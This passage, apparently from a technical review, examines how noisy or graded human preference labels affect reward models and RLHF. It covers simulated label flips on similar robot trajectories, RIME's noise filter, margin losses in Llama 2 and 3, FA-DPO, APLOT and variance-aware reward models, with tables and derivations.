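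Each teacher compares two short clips of a robot's movement, called trajectories, and picks the one with the higher true reward. The researchers then flip 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. With uniform noise, every label is equally likely to flip. With trajectory similarity noise, the flip probability rises as the distance D between the trajectories shrinks, for example as min(1, 1/D²). The researchers train a Bradley–Terry reward model on the labels and use it to train the robot.

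Under this formula, a simulated teacher always picks the worse trajectory when D is 1 or less, so it errs more often on these pairs than a person who sees no difference and guesses.

### Two distances between movements

The raw distance is the L2 (straight-line) distance between two trajectories, each a list of numbers recording the robot's state and actions at every moment of a clip. The list has 1,150 numbers in the HalfCheetah task and 4,500 in Quadruped. Two robots with the same gait could look much alike but be far apart by this measure if one is half a stride ahead of the other.

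The second distance uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a trajectory and reconstruct it. Li and colleagues trained one for each locomotion task on trajectories from an earlier run, then measured the L2 distance between the compressed versions, each 128 to 512 numbers long.

They also tested hybrid noise, which flips the labels of pairs that are both similar and close in predicted reward. The predictions come from the reward model being trained, so the gap in predicted reward can differ from the true quality gap.

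### Returns in three locomotion tasks

The robots learned with RIME, an algorithm for filtering out wrong labels that Cheng, Xiong and colleagues introduced in *RIME* (2024). The table shows the average return, with the standard deviation across five runs. Return is the total true reward in an episode, and its maximum is 1,000.

| Task and share of labels flipped | Uniform | Raw distance | Embedding distance | Hybrid with raw distance |
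|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 10% | 848 ± 99 | 777 ± 139 | 884 ± 163 | 762 ± 134 |
| Walker, 40% | 120 ± 104 | 360 ± 166 | 94 ± 90 | 170 ± 170 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 652 ± 84 | 585 ± 81 | 601 ± 66 | 562 ± 89 |
| HalfCheetah, 40% | 309 ± 102 | 270 ± 161 | 212 ± 107 | 0.04 ± 0.08 |
| Quadruped, 10% | 575 ± 270 | 443 ± 134 | 402 ± 274 | 326 ± 179 |
| Quadruped, 40% | 102 ± 25 | 89 ± 53 | 130 ± 45 | 91 ± 46 |

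In Walker at 40%, raw-distance noise did much less harm than uniform noise, with a difference of 240 (95% interval about 30 to 450). But this is one of 24 comparisons between uniform noise and the two kinds of similarity noise in these tasks, so a few such differences could arise by chance.

Embedding-distance noise lowered returns in HalfCheetah at all four rates, by 24 to 105 points. The average loss was 69 points, with a standard error of 36, and none of the four differences is more than 1.5 times its standard error. In Walker, embedding-distance noise gave higher returns than uniform noise at 10%, 20% and 30%.

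The hybrids lowered returns the most overall. A hybrid of similarity and small predicted gap gave the lowest return of any noise type in six of the 12 combinations of task and rate. A hybrid based on the size of the robot's actions gave the lowest return in four others, though Li and colleagues had tuned its weights separately for each combination.

Similarity did not always account for the harm. In HalfCheetah at 40% noise, flipping the labels of pairs with the smallest predicted gaps, regardless of similarity, also reduced the return almost to zero (2 ± 5), while raw-distance noise alone left it at 270. But in Quadruped at 10% to 30% noise, the raw-distance hybrid did more harm than either type of noise alone.

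### Do errors on similar movements cost little?

Li and colleagues suggest that raw-distance noise is often mild because similar trajectories have similar rewards, so reversing their order matters little. This holds if reward changes smoothly with movement. If the returns of two trajectories a distance D apart can differ by at most L × D, flipping the label on a pair less than 0.1 apart reverses a return gap of at most 0.1L.

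The explanation fails when a small change has a large effect on quality. A ball just inside the goal and one just outside it are close together, but only the first counts as a goal. L is then very large, and flipping the label on a pair of near-copies can reverse a large quality gap. The wrong date in the Moon example is also a small change with a large effect.

Results on three robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark seem at first to contradict the explanation. With RIME, raw-distance noise gave lower returns than uniform noise at every noise rate in both Hammer and Button Press. In Hammer at 10% noise, the return was 1,378 ± 1,176 with raw-distance noise and 4,058 ± 824 with uniform noise.

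But RIME's return depends on how many flipped labels it detects as well as on how harmful the flips are. Li and colleagues also tested PEBBLE (on which RIME is built), RUNE and SURF, none of which filters out wrong labels. The next table shows how many of the 12 settings in each group of tasks had a higher average return under raw-distance noise than under uniform noise.

| Algorithm | Locomotion tasks | Meta-World tasks |
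|---|---|---|
| RIME | 4 | 2 |
| PEBBLE | 5 | 10 |
| RUNE | 5 | 11 |
| SURF | 8 | 7 |

Without a filter, flips on similar pairs usually did less harm than uniform flips in Meta-World, as the explanation predicts, but with RIME they usually did more. In Button Press at 30% noise, PEBBLE's return was 259 with uniform noise and 744 with raw-distance noise. RIME raised both returns, especially the one with uniform noise, to 2,782 and 1,306. Many of the Meta-World differences are smaller than the spread between runs, and the locomotion tasks show no such pattern. The large advantage in Walker at 40% noise also appears with RUNE (248 against 64) but not with PEBBLE (94 against 127).

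### Why RIME misses these flips

RIME compares each label with the reward model's current prediction. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability q, the loss on that label is −ln q. RIME trains on labels whose loss is below a threshold, reverses those whose loss exceeds 3 ln 10 (q below 0.001), and sets aside the rest.

The threshold rests on an assumption that the loss on every correct label is at most some small number ρ. The model then gives the true winner a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so a flipped label has a loss of at least

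−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

With ρ = 0.1, this is 2.35. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it classified as reliable at the last update and adds a tolerance that shrinks during training.

RIME's assumption that flipped labels have high loss fails on near-ties. If the reward model gives the true winner a 95% probability of being preferred, a flipped label has a loss of 3.00 and stands out. If the model gives it 55%, the loss is 0.60 with the correct label and 0.80 with the flipped one, so RIME would keep either. A reward model tends to give similar trajectories similar scores, so flipped labels on those pairs tend to pass the filter.

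Concentrating flips on the most similar pairs can also make the reward model learn the wrong order for those pairs. When 40% of labels are flipped uniformly, 60% are still right for every kind of pair. If the same number of flips fall on the most similar pairs, most of the labels on those pairs can be wrong.

Flipped labels that pass RIME's filter don't necessarily do harm. Li and colleagues built an adversarial teacher that flips the labels RIME is least likely to catch. Compared with uniform noise, this teacher lowered returns at every noise rate in HalfCheetah but raised them at every rate in Walker. Close scores make a flip hard to detect, but they may also mean that it does little damage.

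Li and colleagues ran another test in Walker, in which they dropped the most similar pairs from training in proportion to the share of flipped labels. This consistently gave higher returns than RIME alone. The method resembles REAL's selection of dissimilar pairs, but it requires knowing that the errors depend on similarity and how common the errors are.

### Vision-language models as teachers

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models from the Qwen2.5-VL family as teachers. Each model described two images of a task and then judged which was closer to the goal. In CartPole, the goal is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and returns closer to zero are better.

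| Teacher | Wrong labels | Return with the teacher's labels | Return with as many uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest model's labels were almost as unreliable as coin tosses, but the robot still learned. Li and colleagues found that most errors were on similar images, such as two poles leaning at nearly the same angle in opposite directions. Such images are almost equally good, so this result also fits the gap-only hypothesis. With the larger models, uniform flips gave better returns, but Li and colleagues ran those models with only one random seed.

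In Meta-World Soccer, the models were wrong 30% to 46% of the time, and no robot solved the task with either kind of noise. In one case, a model failed to detect that the ball was already in the goal. That difference was hard to see but decisive, as in the label-flip hypothesis.

The procedure follows *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which plots the accuracy of a model's labels against the difference between two images, measured as the gap in true progress on the task. The plot therefore cannot separate the effect of visual similarity from that of a small quality gap.

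### Learning a flip probability for each pair

RIME judges each label by its loss alone. *When Human Preferences Flip*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, instead estimates how likely each label is to be wrong from features of the pair. Its method, FA-DPO, builds the label-flip formula into the loss. If ε is the flip probability and p is the model's probability for the recorded winner before any flip, the loss is

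−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

A logistic regression predicts ε from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards. For each of these, it uses the pair's average and absolute difference. After a warm-up for the regression, training alternates between the language model and the regression.

The size of each update shows the effect. Ordinary DPO weights a label by 1 − p, while FA-DPO multiplies that weight by

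(1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

If the model gives the recorded winner a 10% chance, the weight is 0.90 when ε is 0 and 0.11 when ε is 0.3. At ε = 0.5 the label has no effect, and above that the update shifts the model towards the other response.

A single pair cannot determine both p and ε. If 70% of the recorded labels favor one response, p could be 0.7 with no flips, or 0.9 with a flip rate of 25%. FA-DPO can separate the two only if flips follow its features across many pairs. The paper proves that training recovers the right preferences if ε is correct, and that the regression converges to the right ε if p is correct. Neither theorem guarantees success when the method has to learn both.

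To test FA-DPO, the researchers flipped labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences. A randomly initialised logistic model used the same kinds of feature to assign each label a flip probability, and the researchers flipped every label with a probability above 0.8. FA-DPO could use only length to predict the flips. The table shows how often each trained model assigned the higher implicit reward to the preferred response in unaltered test pairs.

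| Model and share of labels flipped | DPO | Best competing method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B, 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20% | 73.9% | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

With 40% of labels flipped, Llama's answers beat its answers from before preference training 68.5% of the time with FA-DPO and 56.1% with DPO. With no added flips, Pythia's win rates were nearly equal (66.9% with FA-DPO and 67.0% with DPO), so there is little evidence that FA-DPO corrects errors already in real labels.

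The artificial flips also suited the method, and human errors may be harder to predict. In the paper's plotted example, the predicted flip probability correlated at 0.94 with the true probability and at 0.95 with average response length, so length alone was enough to predict most of the flips.

FA-DPO has no feature for similarity, although researchers could add the cosine between the two responses. Even then, it would cover only one of similarity's two possible effects, because a flip probability can pull the choice probability towards one half or reverse the preference, but it cannot make a comparison easier than the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

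### From robot movements to text

The robot experiments show that the same number of wrong labels can do very different amounts of damage depending on which pairs are mislabeled. This should also hold for text, since the loss function is the same. But the amount of damage, and even whether similarity increased or reduced it, varied too much between tasks and algorithms to generalize to text.

Reward models also score trajectories and text differently. A trajectory's score is the sum of its rewards at each moment, so correct labels on other clips that pass through the same states can offset a flipped label. A text reward model usually gives one score to a whole response, which annotators may have compared only once.

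In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), robots still learned when every preference label was wrong, because the algorithm also gave them a true reward for completing the task. A chatbot trained only on a reward model has no true reward to learn from.

The simulated flip rates may be realistic for some text datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated error rates of 39% for HH-RLHF, 48% for SHP and 4% for HelpSteer, using software that flags suspicious labels. But the method treats each response separately, so a good response that lost to a better one may count as an error.

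Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet RIME trained the robot to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels. The contradictions may reflect both mistakes and different ideas of a good backflip.

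## Margin labels in Llama 2 and after

A label that records only the winner can't show whether annotators agreed because one response was much better or because the comparison was easy. One remedy is to ask annotators how much better the winner was, as Meta did for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different versions of the model, and graded their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure" (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons.

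These grades are margin labels. Each grade sets a number m, the margin, in the loss:

−ln σ(r_w − r_l − m).

With m = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With m = 1, the loss is 0.69 when the preferred response leads by 1, the same as for two equally scored responses without a margin. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the annotator gave a higher grade.

### Accuracy by grade

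Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins for the helpfulness reward model. Accuracy here is how often the model scored the annotator's choice higher on held-out pairs.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins (m) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | – |
| Large margins (m) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Accuracy with no margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
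| Accuracy with small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy with large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Both sets of margins helped most on the pairs with the highest grade. Large margins slightly lowered accuracy on the near-ties, from 54.5% to 54.3%, but this could easily be chance. With 5,000 near-tied test pairs, for example, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. An accuracy of 55% may also be close to the maximum for this grade, because if annotators split 55 to 45 on a pair, no model can match more than 55% of their labels.

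Touvron and colleagues describe the responses in pairs with low grades as "similar", meaning that annotators saw little difference in quality. They did not measure how alike the texts were. The proportion of near-ties grew as the language models improved over the project, so a growing share of the data had a margin of zero.

### What a margin does to the reward gap

Suppose a share p of labels favours response i over response j, and everyone gives the same grade. Let Δ be the reward of i minus the reward of j. The average loss is

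−p ln σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) ln σ(−Δ − m),

and it is lowest where

p · σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) · σ(m + Δ).

With o = p/(1 − p) for the odds and x = e^Δ, the condition becomes x² − (o − 1)e^m · x − o = 0, which has one positive solution. The table gives the fitted gap for the large margins.

| Share favouring i | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 1.55 |
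| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 2.71 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 4.08 | 5.08 |

When the labels are evenly split, the effects of the two groups cancel and the gap stays at 0. Close to an even split, the margin multiplies the gap by about (1 + e^m)/2, which is 1.9 for m = 1 and 10.5 for m = 3. A large margin therefore turns a slight majority into a substantial gap. This may help explain why Touvron and colleagues saw the rewards separate into two clusters, more sharply with the larger margins. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards.

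Annotators who prefer different responses can also give different grades. Suppose half call i "significantly better" and half call j "slightly better". With the large margins, the condition becomes σ(3 − Δ) = σ(1 + Δ), so Δ = 1, whereas the votes alone would give Δ = 0.

Whether the margin is an improvement depends on what the grades measure. If annotators grade the quality gap, the margin adds information that the votes lack. If they grade their own confidence, it mostly repeats what agreement between annotators already shows, because people tend to agree on choices they find easy. The lowest grade, "negligibly better/unsure", combines the two. Touvron and colleagues report that annotators agreed more on pairs with higher grades, but this would happen whether the grades measured the quality gap or confidence.

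### An obvious typo

Suppose annotators compare two accounts of the Moon landing that are identical except that one misspells Armstrong's name in the title. The quality gap is small, but the error is easy to see, so 95% choose the correct version. In another pair, one response is an accurate timeline and the other is a lively story with several invented facts. Only 75% choose the timeline, even though the quality gap is large, because the different formats make the responses hard to compare.

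| How annotators grade | Gap for the typo | Gap for the invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| No grades | 2.94 | 1.10 |
| By quality gap: typo "slightly better", facts "significantly better" | 3.90 | 3.70 |
| By confidence: typo "significantly better", facts "slightly better" | 5.89 | 1.78 |

Without grades, the Bradley–Terry fit penalises the typo more than the invented facts. Adding a margin based on grades nearly equalises the two penalties if the grades measure the quality gap, but widens the difference if they measure confidence.

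Even accurate grades don't fully correct the order in this example, because a positive margin can't reduce the gap of 2.94 that comes from the typo being easy to spot. A margin also doesn't help when annotators overlook a difference, such as the wrong date, because an even split gives a gap of zero with or without a margin.

### Llama 3 removes the margin

Meta collected four grades again for Llama 3, renaming the lowest "marginally better". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says the margin was removed from the loss because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling", but gives no figures. A larger dataset may let the reward model estimate agreement more precisely, so the grades add less. More labels would not correct for differences in how hard the pairs are to compare.

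The developers still used the grades to select data. They kept pairs in which annotators called the chosen response "significantly better" or "better", and discarded "samples with similar responses". Here too, "similar" appears to mean that the pair received a low grade. The same report describes a separate filter based on cosine similarity, but the developers used it to remove near-duplicate dialogues from the supervised fine-tuning data. REAL cited Llama 3's filtering in support of choosing dissimilar pairs, but a filter based on grades would keep two near-copies if one contained an obvious and serious error, and would remove two very different responses of equal quality.

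Removing near-ties can also distort the rewards. People forced to choose between the equal rectangles B and C would probably grade their choice "marginally better". If the filter removed those comparisons, C's false lead over B would grow from 0.27 to 1.03.

Llama 3's annotators also edited some of the chosen responses to improve them. The developers then ranked the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. An edited response is often a near-copy of the original, so the dataset probably gained many pairs with similar wording even as the filter removed pairs with similar quality. Pukdee and colleagues' warning about edited pairs applies here because the ranking assumes that every edit was an improvement, but a separate annotator comparing the two versions might not notice the change or might prefer the original.

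### Margins, weights and ratings on the same data

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of using human grades. Annotators first rated the two responses in a HelpSteer2 pair separately for qualities such as helpfulness. They then chose the better response and graded it as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie.

The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three grades were far apart, and another 22% on which the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, largely because the researchers had removed outlying grades and the pairs whose grades still disagreed.

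Their data offer some evidence that grades track the quality gap. The average grade correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. Of the pairs with a strong preference, 93% differed by 3 or 4 points in helpfulness. The ratings and grades came from the same annotators in the same task, though, so someone who had just rated two responses 4 and 1 may have chosen "much better" to be consistent. Averaging also makes the grade depend partly on how much annotators agree. Two grades of "slightly better" and one of "slightly worse" average to almost zero, even if each annotator saw a clear but different merit.

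Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested the Llama 2 loss with margins of 1, 2 and 3, and a scaled loss that multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade:

−m ln σ(r_w − r_l).

A grade of 3 then counts as much as three ordinary labels. If everyone gives a pair the same grade, scaling multiplies the labels for both responses by the same number and leaves the pair's ideal gap unchanged, so a 75% share still gives a gap of 1.10. The weights matter when one set of scores cannot fit all the pairs, because the fit favours pairs with higher grades.

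They also trained a regression model to predict each response's helpfulness rating by minimising the squared error. The table shows each model's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response.

| Loss | Overall | Good against great responses | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| With margin | 91.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
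| Scaled by grade | 92.7% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | 84.2% | 94.6% | 95.8% |

Adding the margin left overall accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy on pairs of a good and a great response, where quality gaps are probably small. All three pairwise losses did better when training started from the regression model instead. Bradley–Terry reached 92.7%, the version with the margin 93.0% and the scaled version 93.7%. RewardBench tests only whether the better response gets the higher score, so these figures don't show which loss gives the most accurate score gaps.

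Regression has an advantage if similarity affects comparisons, because it learns from a rating of each response and agreement on a pair is not part of the loss. The annotators saw both responses before rating either, however, so similarity could still influence the ratings.

A margin can also be a constant that doesn't depend on human grades. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model with several losses that separate the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The model scored 93.8% on RewardBench with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and 93.3% with a hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred response leads by a fixed margin. It scored 92.3% with a loss that aims for the same lead in every pair. These differences are small, given that removing about 5,000 training pairs whose prompts may have overlapped with the benchmark raised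 the Bradley–Terry score by 0.5 points. The result is evidence against forcing one margin on every pair, but the experiment didn't test whether human grades help.

### Grades as probabilities

A developer can also turn a grade into a target probability. If the target for response i is z, the loss is

−z ln σ(Δ) − (1 − z) ln σ(−Δ).

A target of 1 gives the ordinary loss, and a target of 0.5 represents a tie. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes setting a target for each grade, and criticises Llama 3 for merging its top two grades and discarding the rest.

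They also suggest defining each grade. Instructions would tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population prefers the response, which makes the target 0.75 and the fitted gap 1.10. The method assumes that the average target equals the true share of people who prefer i. If that share is 80%, annotators who can say only "better", "same" or "worse" might choose "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40%, for an average target of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

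Under this assumption, finer grades leave the average loss unchanged but reduce the noise. In the 80% example, the variance of one label is 0.16 with two options and 0.06 with three, so matching the precision of the three-option labels would take about 2.7 times as many two-option labels. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove this benefit more generally. In their experiments, finer grades improved accuracy on data like the training set and on other data, and replacing a certain proportion of the training pairs with ties also helped.

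These definitions remove the ambiguity in the grades, but they do so by making the grades measure agreement. An annotator who sees the misspelt name should expect nearly everyone to choose the clean copy, and so should give the highest grade. The reward model would learn more precisely how often people prefer the clean copy, but it would still assign a large quality gap to a pair that is merely easy to compare.

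*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) instead treats the grade as the size of the quality difference. A difference of g receives a target preference probability of σ(γg), where γ sets the scale, so the fitted gap is γg. If annotators report a small difference for the typo, the fitted gap is small even when all of them choose the clean copy. Unlike a positive margin, this target can reduce an inflated gap, but only if the grades measure quality. If they measure confidence instead, the gap would still be inflated when annotators are confident about a small difference.

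People may find it easier to compare two differences than to put a number on each. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) adds labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger. The reward model's current gap for the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one. In the Moon example, a labeller would say that the invented facts matter more than the typo. If the typo's gap stayed at 2.94, using it as the margin would raise the gap for the invented facts from 1.10 to 3.64.

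*ResponseRank* (2025) also learns preference strength from signals other than the winner labels. It works best when these signals are readily available and reliable.

### Strength estimated by ten reward models

Most datasets have no grades, so some researchers estimate preference strength from the winner labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. They measured preference strength as the average reward gap between the recorded winner and loser. A refusal to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher than an answer that gave one. Two nearly interchangeable questions about what kind of running programme the user wanted differed by 0.003.

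The average gap was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so on those pairs the ten models together favoured the rejected response. On the validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gap, 54.4% of those with a gap near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The lowest group therefore probably contains many wrong labels, although GPT-4 and the reward models could share some biases.

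Reward models trained only on the weakest fifth of the pairs did worse than chance on the validation set. Those trained on the next fifth did about as well as chance, and the stronger pairs were useful. Reversing the labels on the weakest pairs made those pairs useful too.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues then used the estimated strength as a margin. (Their printed formula puts it outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, but their description matches the Llama 2 loss.) This margin can be negative. If the ensemble has learned a gap of G in favour of i, the margin is G for labels that favour i and −G for labels that favour j. The average loss for the pair becomes

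−p ln σ(Δ − G) − (1 − p) ln σ(G − Δ).

The expected loss is lowest when Δ equals G plus the log-odds of p. If the ensemble had learned the Bradley–Terry gap exactly, G would equal the log-odds, and the new gap would be twice the old one. Doubling every gap preserves the order of the responses and the relative sizes of the gaps, so any benefit must come from how the network learns or from differences between the ensemble and an exact fit.

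In the experiments, margins improved validation accuracy on the original labels. But accuracy with the margin alone peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then fell, as it did with ordinary training. It also fluctuated on a validation set that GPT-4 had relabelled. Methods that reversed or softened suspicious labels were more stable, with or without a margin.

Softening, or label smoothing, gives the recorded winner a target of 1 − α instead of 1. If α is 0.1 and i is the recorded winner in 75% of labels, the average target for i is 70% and the fitted gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85. A 10% flip rate would shrink the gap by the same amount. Smoothing can stop a network from becoming too confident in wrong labels, but it doesn't restore a gap that label flips have already reduced.

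The ensemble adds no information from humans, so the researchers could not distinguish a pair in which annotators missed a serious error from a pair of equally good responses.

### Larger margins for similar responses

Llama 2 gives small margins to pairs that annotators consider close. In *APLOT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) aim to do almost the reverse, giving larger margins to pairs of responses that are similar in meaning and close in predicted reward. They argue that reward models have difficulty distinguishing such responses and therefore need a stronger training signal.

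Their method gives a preferred response i and a rejected response j the cost

γS + (1 − γ)(1 − σ(d)),

where S is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, d is the predicted reward of i minus that of j, and γ balances the two. A value of 0.5 worked best. The method calculates this cost for every combination of preferred and rejected responses in a training batch, including responses to different prompts. It then uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two groups at the lowest total cost. A preferred response's margin is the sum of its costs, weighted by how strongly it matches each rejected response.

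The matching may work against the stated aim. Because it penalizes pairing similar responses, it tends to pair a response with dissimilar ones, often from other prompts. The similarity between a preferred response and its own rejected partner may therefore have little influence on the margin. The embeddings also include the prompt, unlike REAL's.

Li, Feng and colleagues used 40,000 preference pairs to train a small reward model based on Gemma 2B. They took the scores for the competing methods from an earlier paper.

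| Test | Bradley–Terry | Fixed margin of 1 | APLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 68.8% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 69.8% | 81.3% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 66.1% | 74.1% |

The advantage was much less clear in a larger model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with APLOT on the Skywork data scored 92.1% on RewardBench, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues' model of the same size, trained on the same data with the ordinary loss, scored 92.5%. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the APLOT model scored higher, 71.7% to 70.1%. Training the existing Skywork model further with APLOT raised its RewardBench score to 94.4%.

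Whether similar responses should get larger margins depends on whether similarity mainly makes labels noisier or makes the comparison easier. When a 30% flip rate has shrunk a true gap of 1 to a fitted gap of 0.37, a margin of 1 raises the fitted gap to 0.68, closer to the true one. If similarity makes the comparison easier, as with the typo, the fitted gap is already too large and the margin increases it further.

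When Li, Feng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the training labels, APLOT's average accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 72.4% for Bradley–Terry. They chose the corrupted labels at random, so the test doesn't show how APLOT performs when flips are concentrated on similar pairs. APLOT also uses no new human information, since both the similarities and the reward gaps come from the model it is training.

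Ada-Pref, which *ResponseRank* discusses as an alternative to its own approach, also uses no external signals but adjusts in the other direction. It learns a scaling factor for each pair, with smaller factors for ambiguous pairs, so the reward model can learn smaller reward gaps for them.

### Filtering by reward difference

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed pairs with small estimated reward differences instead of changing the loss. They trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the absolute difference between the two responses' rewards, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest differences. This filter uses the initial model's estimates, whereas Llama 3's relied on human grades.

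Their theoretical argument is that a single label represents a lopsided pair better than a close one. If the true share is p, recording only the winner gives the loss an error of

(1 − p) × |Δ|.

Lin, Lu and colleagues average the two factors separately and conclude that a high p reduces the error. But they also define p as σ(Δ), so the factors depend on each other. A tied pair (Δ = 0) has no error, and the error is largest when the gap is about 1.28, so the formula doesn't justify removing the closest pairs first.

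The experimental results were more favourable. Lin, Lu and colleagues trained a language model with each reward model, then asked GPT-4 to compare the language model's answers with the preferred responses in the test data. The table gives the win rates on 512 prompts.

| Language model | Reward model trained on all pairs | On a random subset | On the pairs with the largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
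| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Each filtered figure is the best result from several subset sizes, from 40% to 60% of the data. The researchers chose the size using the same win rates, so the figures are somewhat optimistic, but the random subsets had the same advantage. A win rate near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the gains for Llama 2 and Mistral are too large to be due to chance alone.

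The filtered reward models were no more accurate than the others on held-out labels, but they predicted those labels with more confidence, meaning they gave larger reward gaps. Larger gaps may therefore explain the better language models more than better ranking does, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments on training speed.

GPT-4's judgements also varied with the estimated difference. Lin, Lu and colleagues asked it to compare 512 pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, it gave the same answer all 12 times on more than half, and its accuracy against the original labels was 83%. Among the fifth with the smallest differences, it gave the same answer every time on less than 40%, and its accuracy was below 50%.

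Because the filter uses the absolute difference, it keeps pairs where the initial model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues would have treated those labels as probable errors and reversed them. The filter also tends to discard pairs of nearly identical responses, including those labelled correctly by annotators who spotted the wrong date.

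## Reward models that learn a noise level

Margins and filters keep the Bradley–Terry assumption that every comparison is equally noisy. Another remedy is a heteroscedastic reward model, which drops that assumption and learns how noisy each judgement is. If 60% of annotators prefer one of two responses, a standard reward model has to fit a small reward gap, while a heteroscedastic model could fit a large gap with a lot of noise.

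Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, built a reward model of this kind from the Thurstonian model. Their network predicts the mean r and the standard deviation s of each response's momentary value, so the preference probability is

P(1 over 2) = Φ((r_1 − r_2) / √(s_1² + s_2²)).

The variances add up because the model treats the errors on the two responses as independent.

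### Why preference labels cannot fix both quantities

The probability depends only on the ratio of the gap to the noise. A gap of 1 with standard deviations of 1 gives the better response 76% of the votes, and so does a gap of 2 with standard deviations of 2. Fang and colleagues prove that no choice probability changes if all the means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same positive number, or if a constant is added to all the means. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the noise in advance, so rescaling its rewards does change the probabilities.

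A developer could try to do the same by setting the average standard deviation to 1. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier can differ between prompts. If we multiply the means and standard deviations of all answers about the Moon landing by ten and leave those about cooking unchanged, the labels are exactly as likely as before. Reinforcement learning would then put much more weight on the Moon answers.

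There is also too little data on each prompt. With N responses there are 2N unknowns, or 2N − 2 once we fix the level and the scale. Comparing every pair gives N(N − 1)/2 probabilities, so there are fewer equations than unknowns when N is below 4. Most preference datasets have two responses per prompt, which give only one probability, so the network has to pool data across prompts.

### Two thresholds

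Fang and colleagues add labels on single responses, which they call anchors. Each anchor label records whether a response's momentary value exceeds a fixed threshold. Two thresholds, τ_1 < τ_2, sort responses into three classes, such as bad, normal and good. The probability of exceeding threshold k is

q_k = Φ((r − τ_k) / s).

Let z_k be the number for which Φ(z_k) = q_k. Then r − τ_1 = s·z_1 and r − τ_2 = s·z_2, and subtracting one from the other gives

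s = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2) and r = τ_1 + s·z_1.

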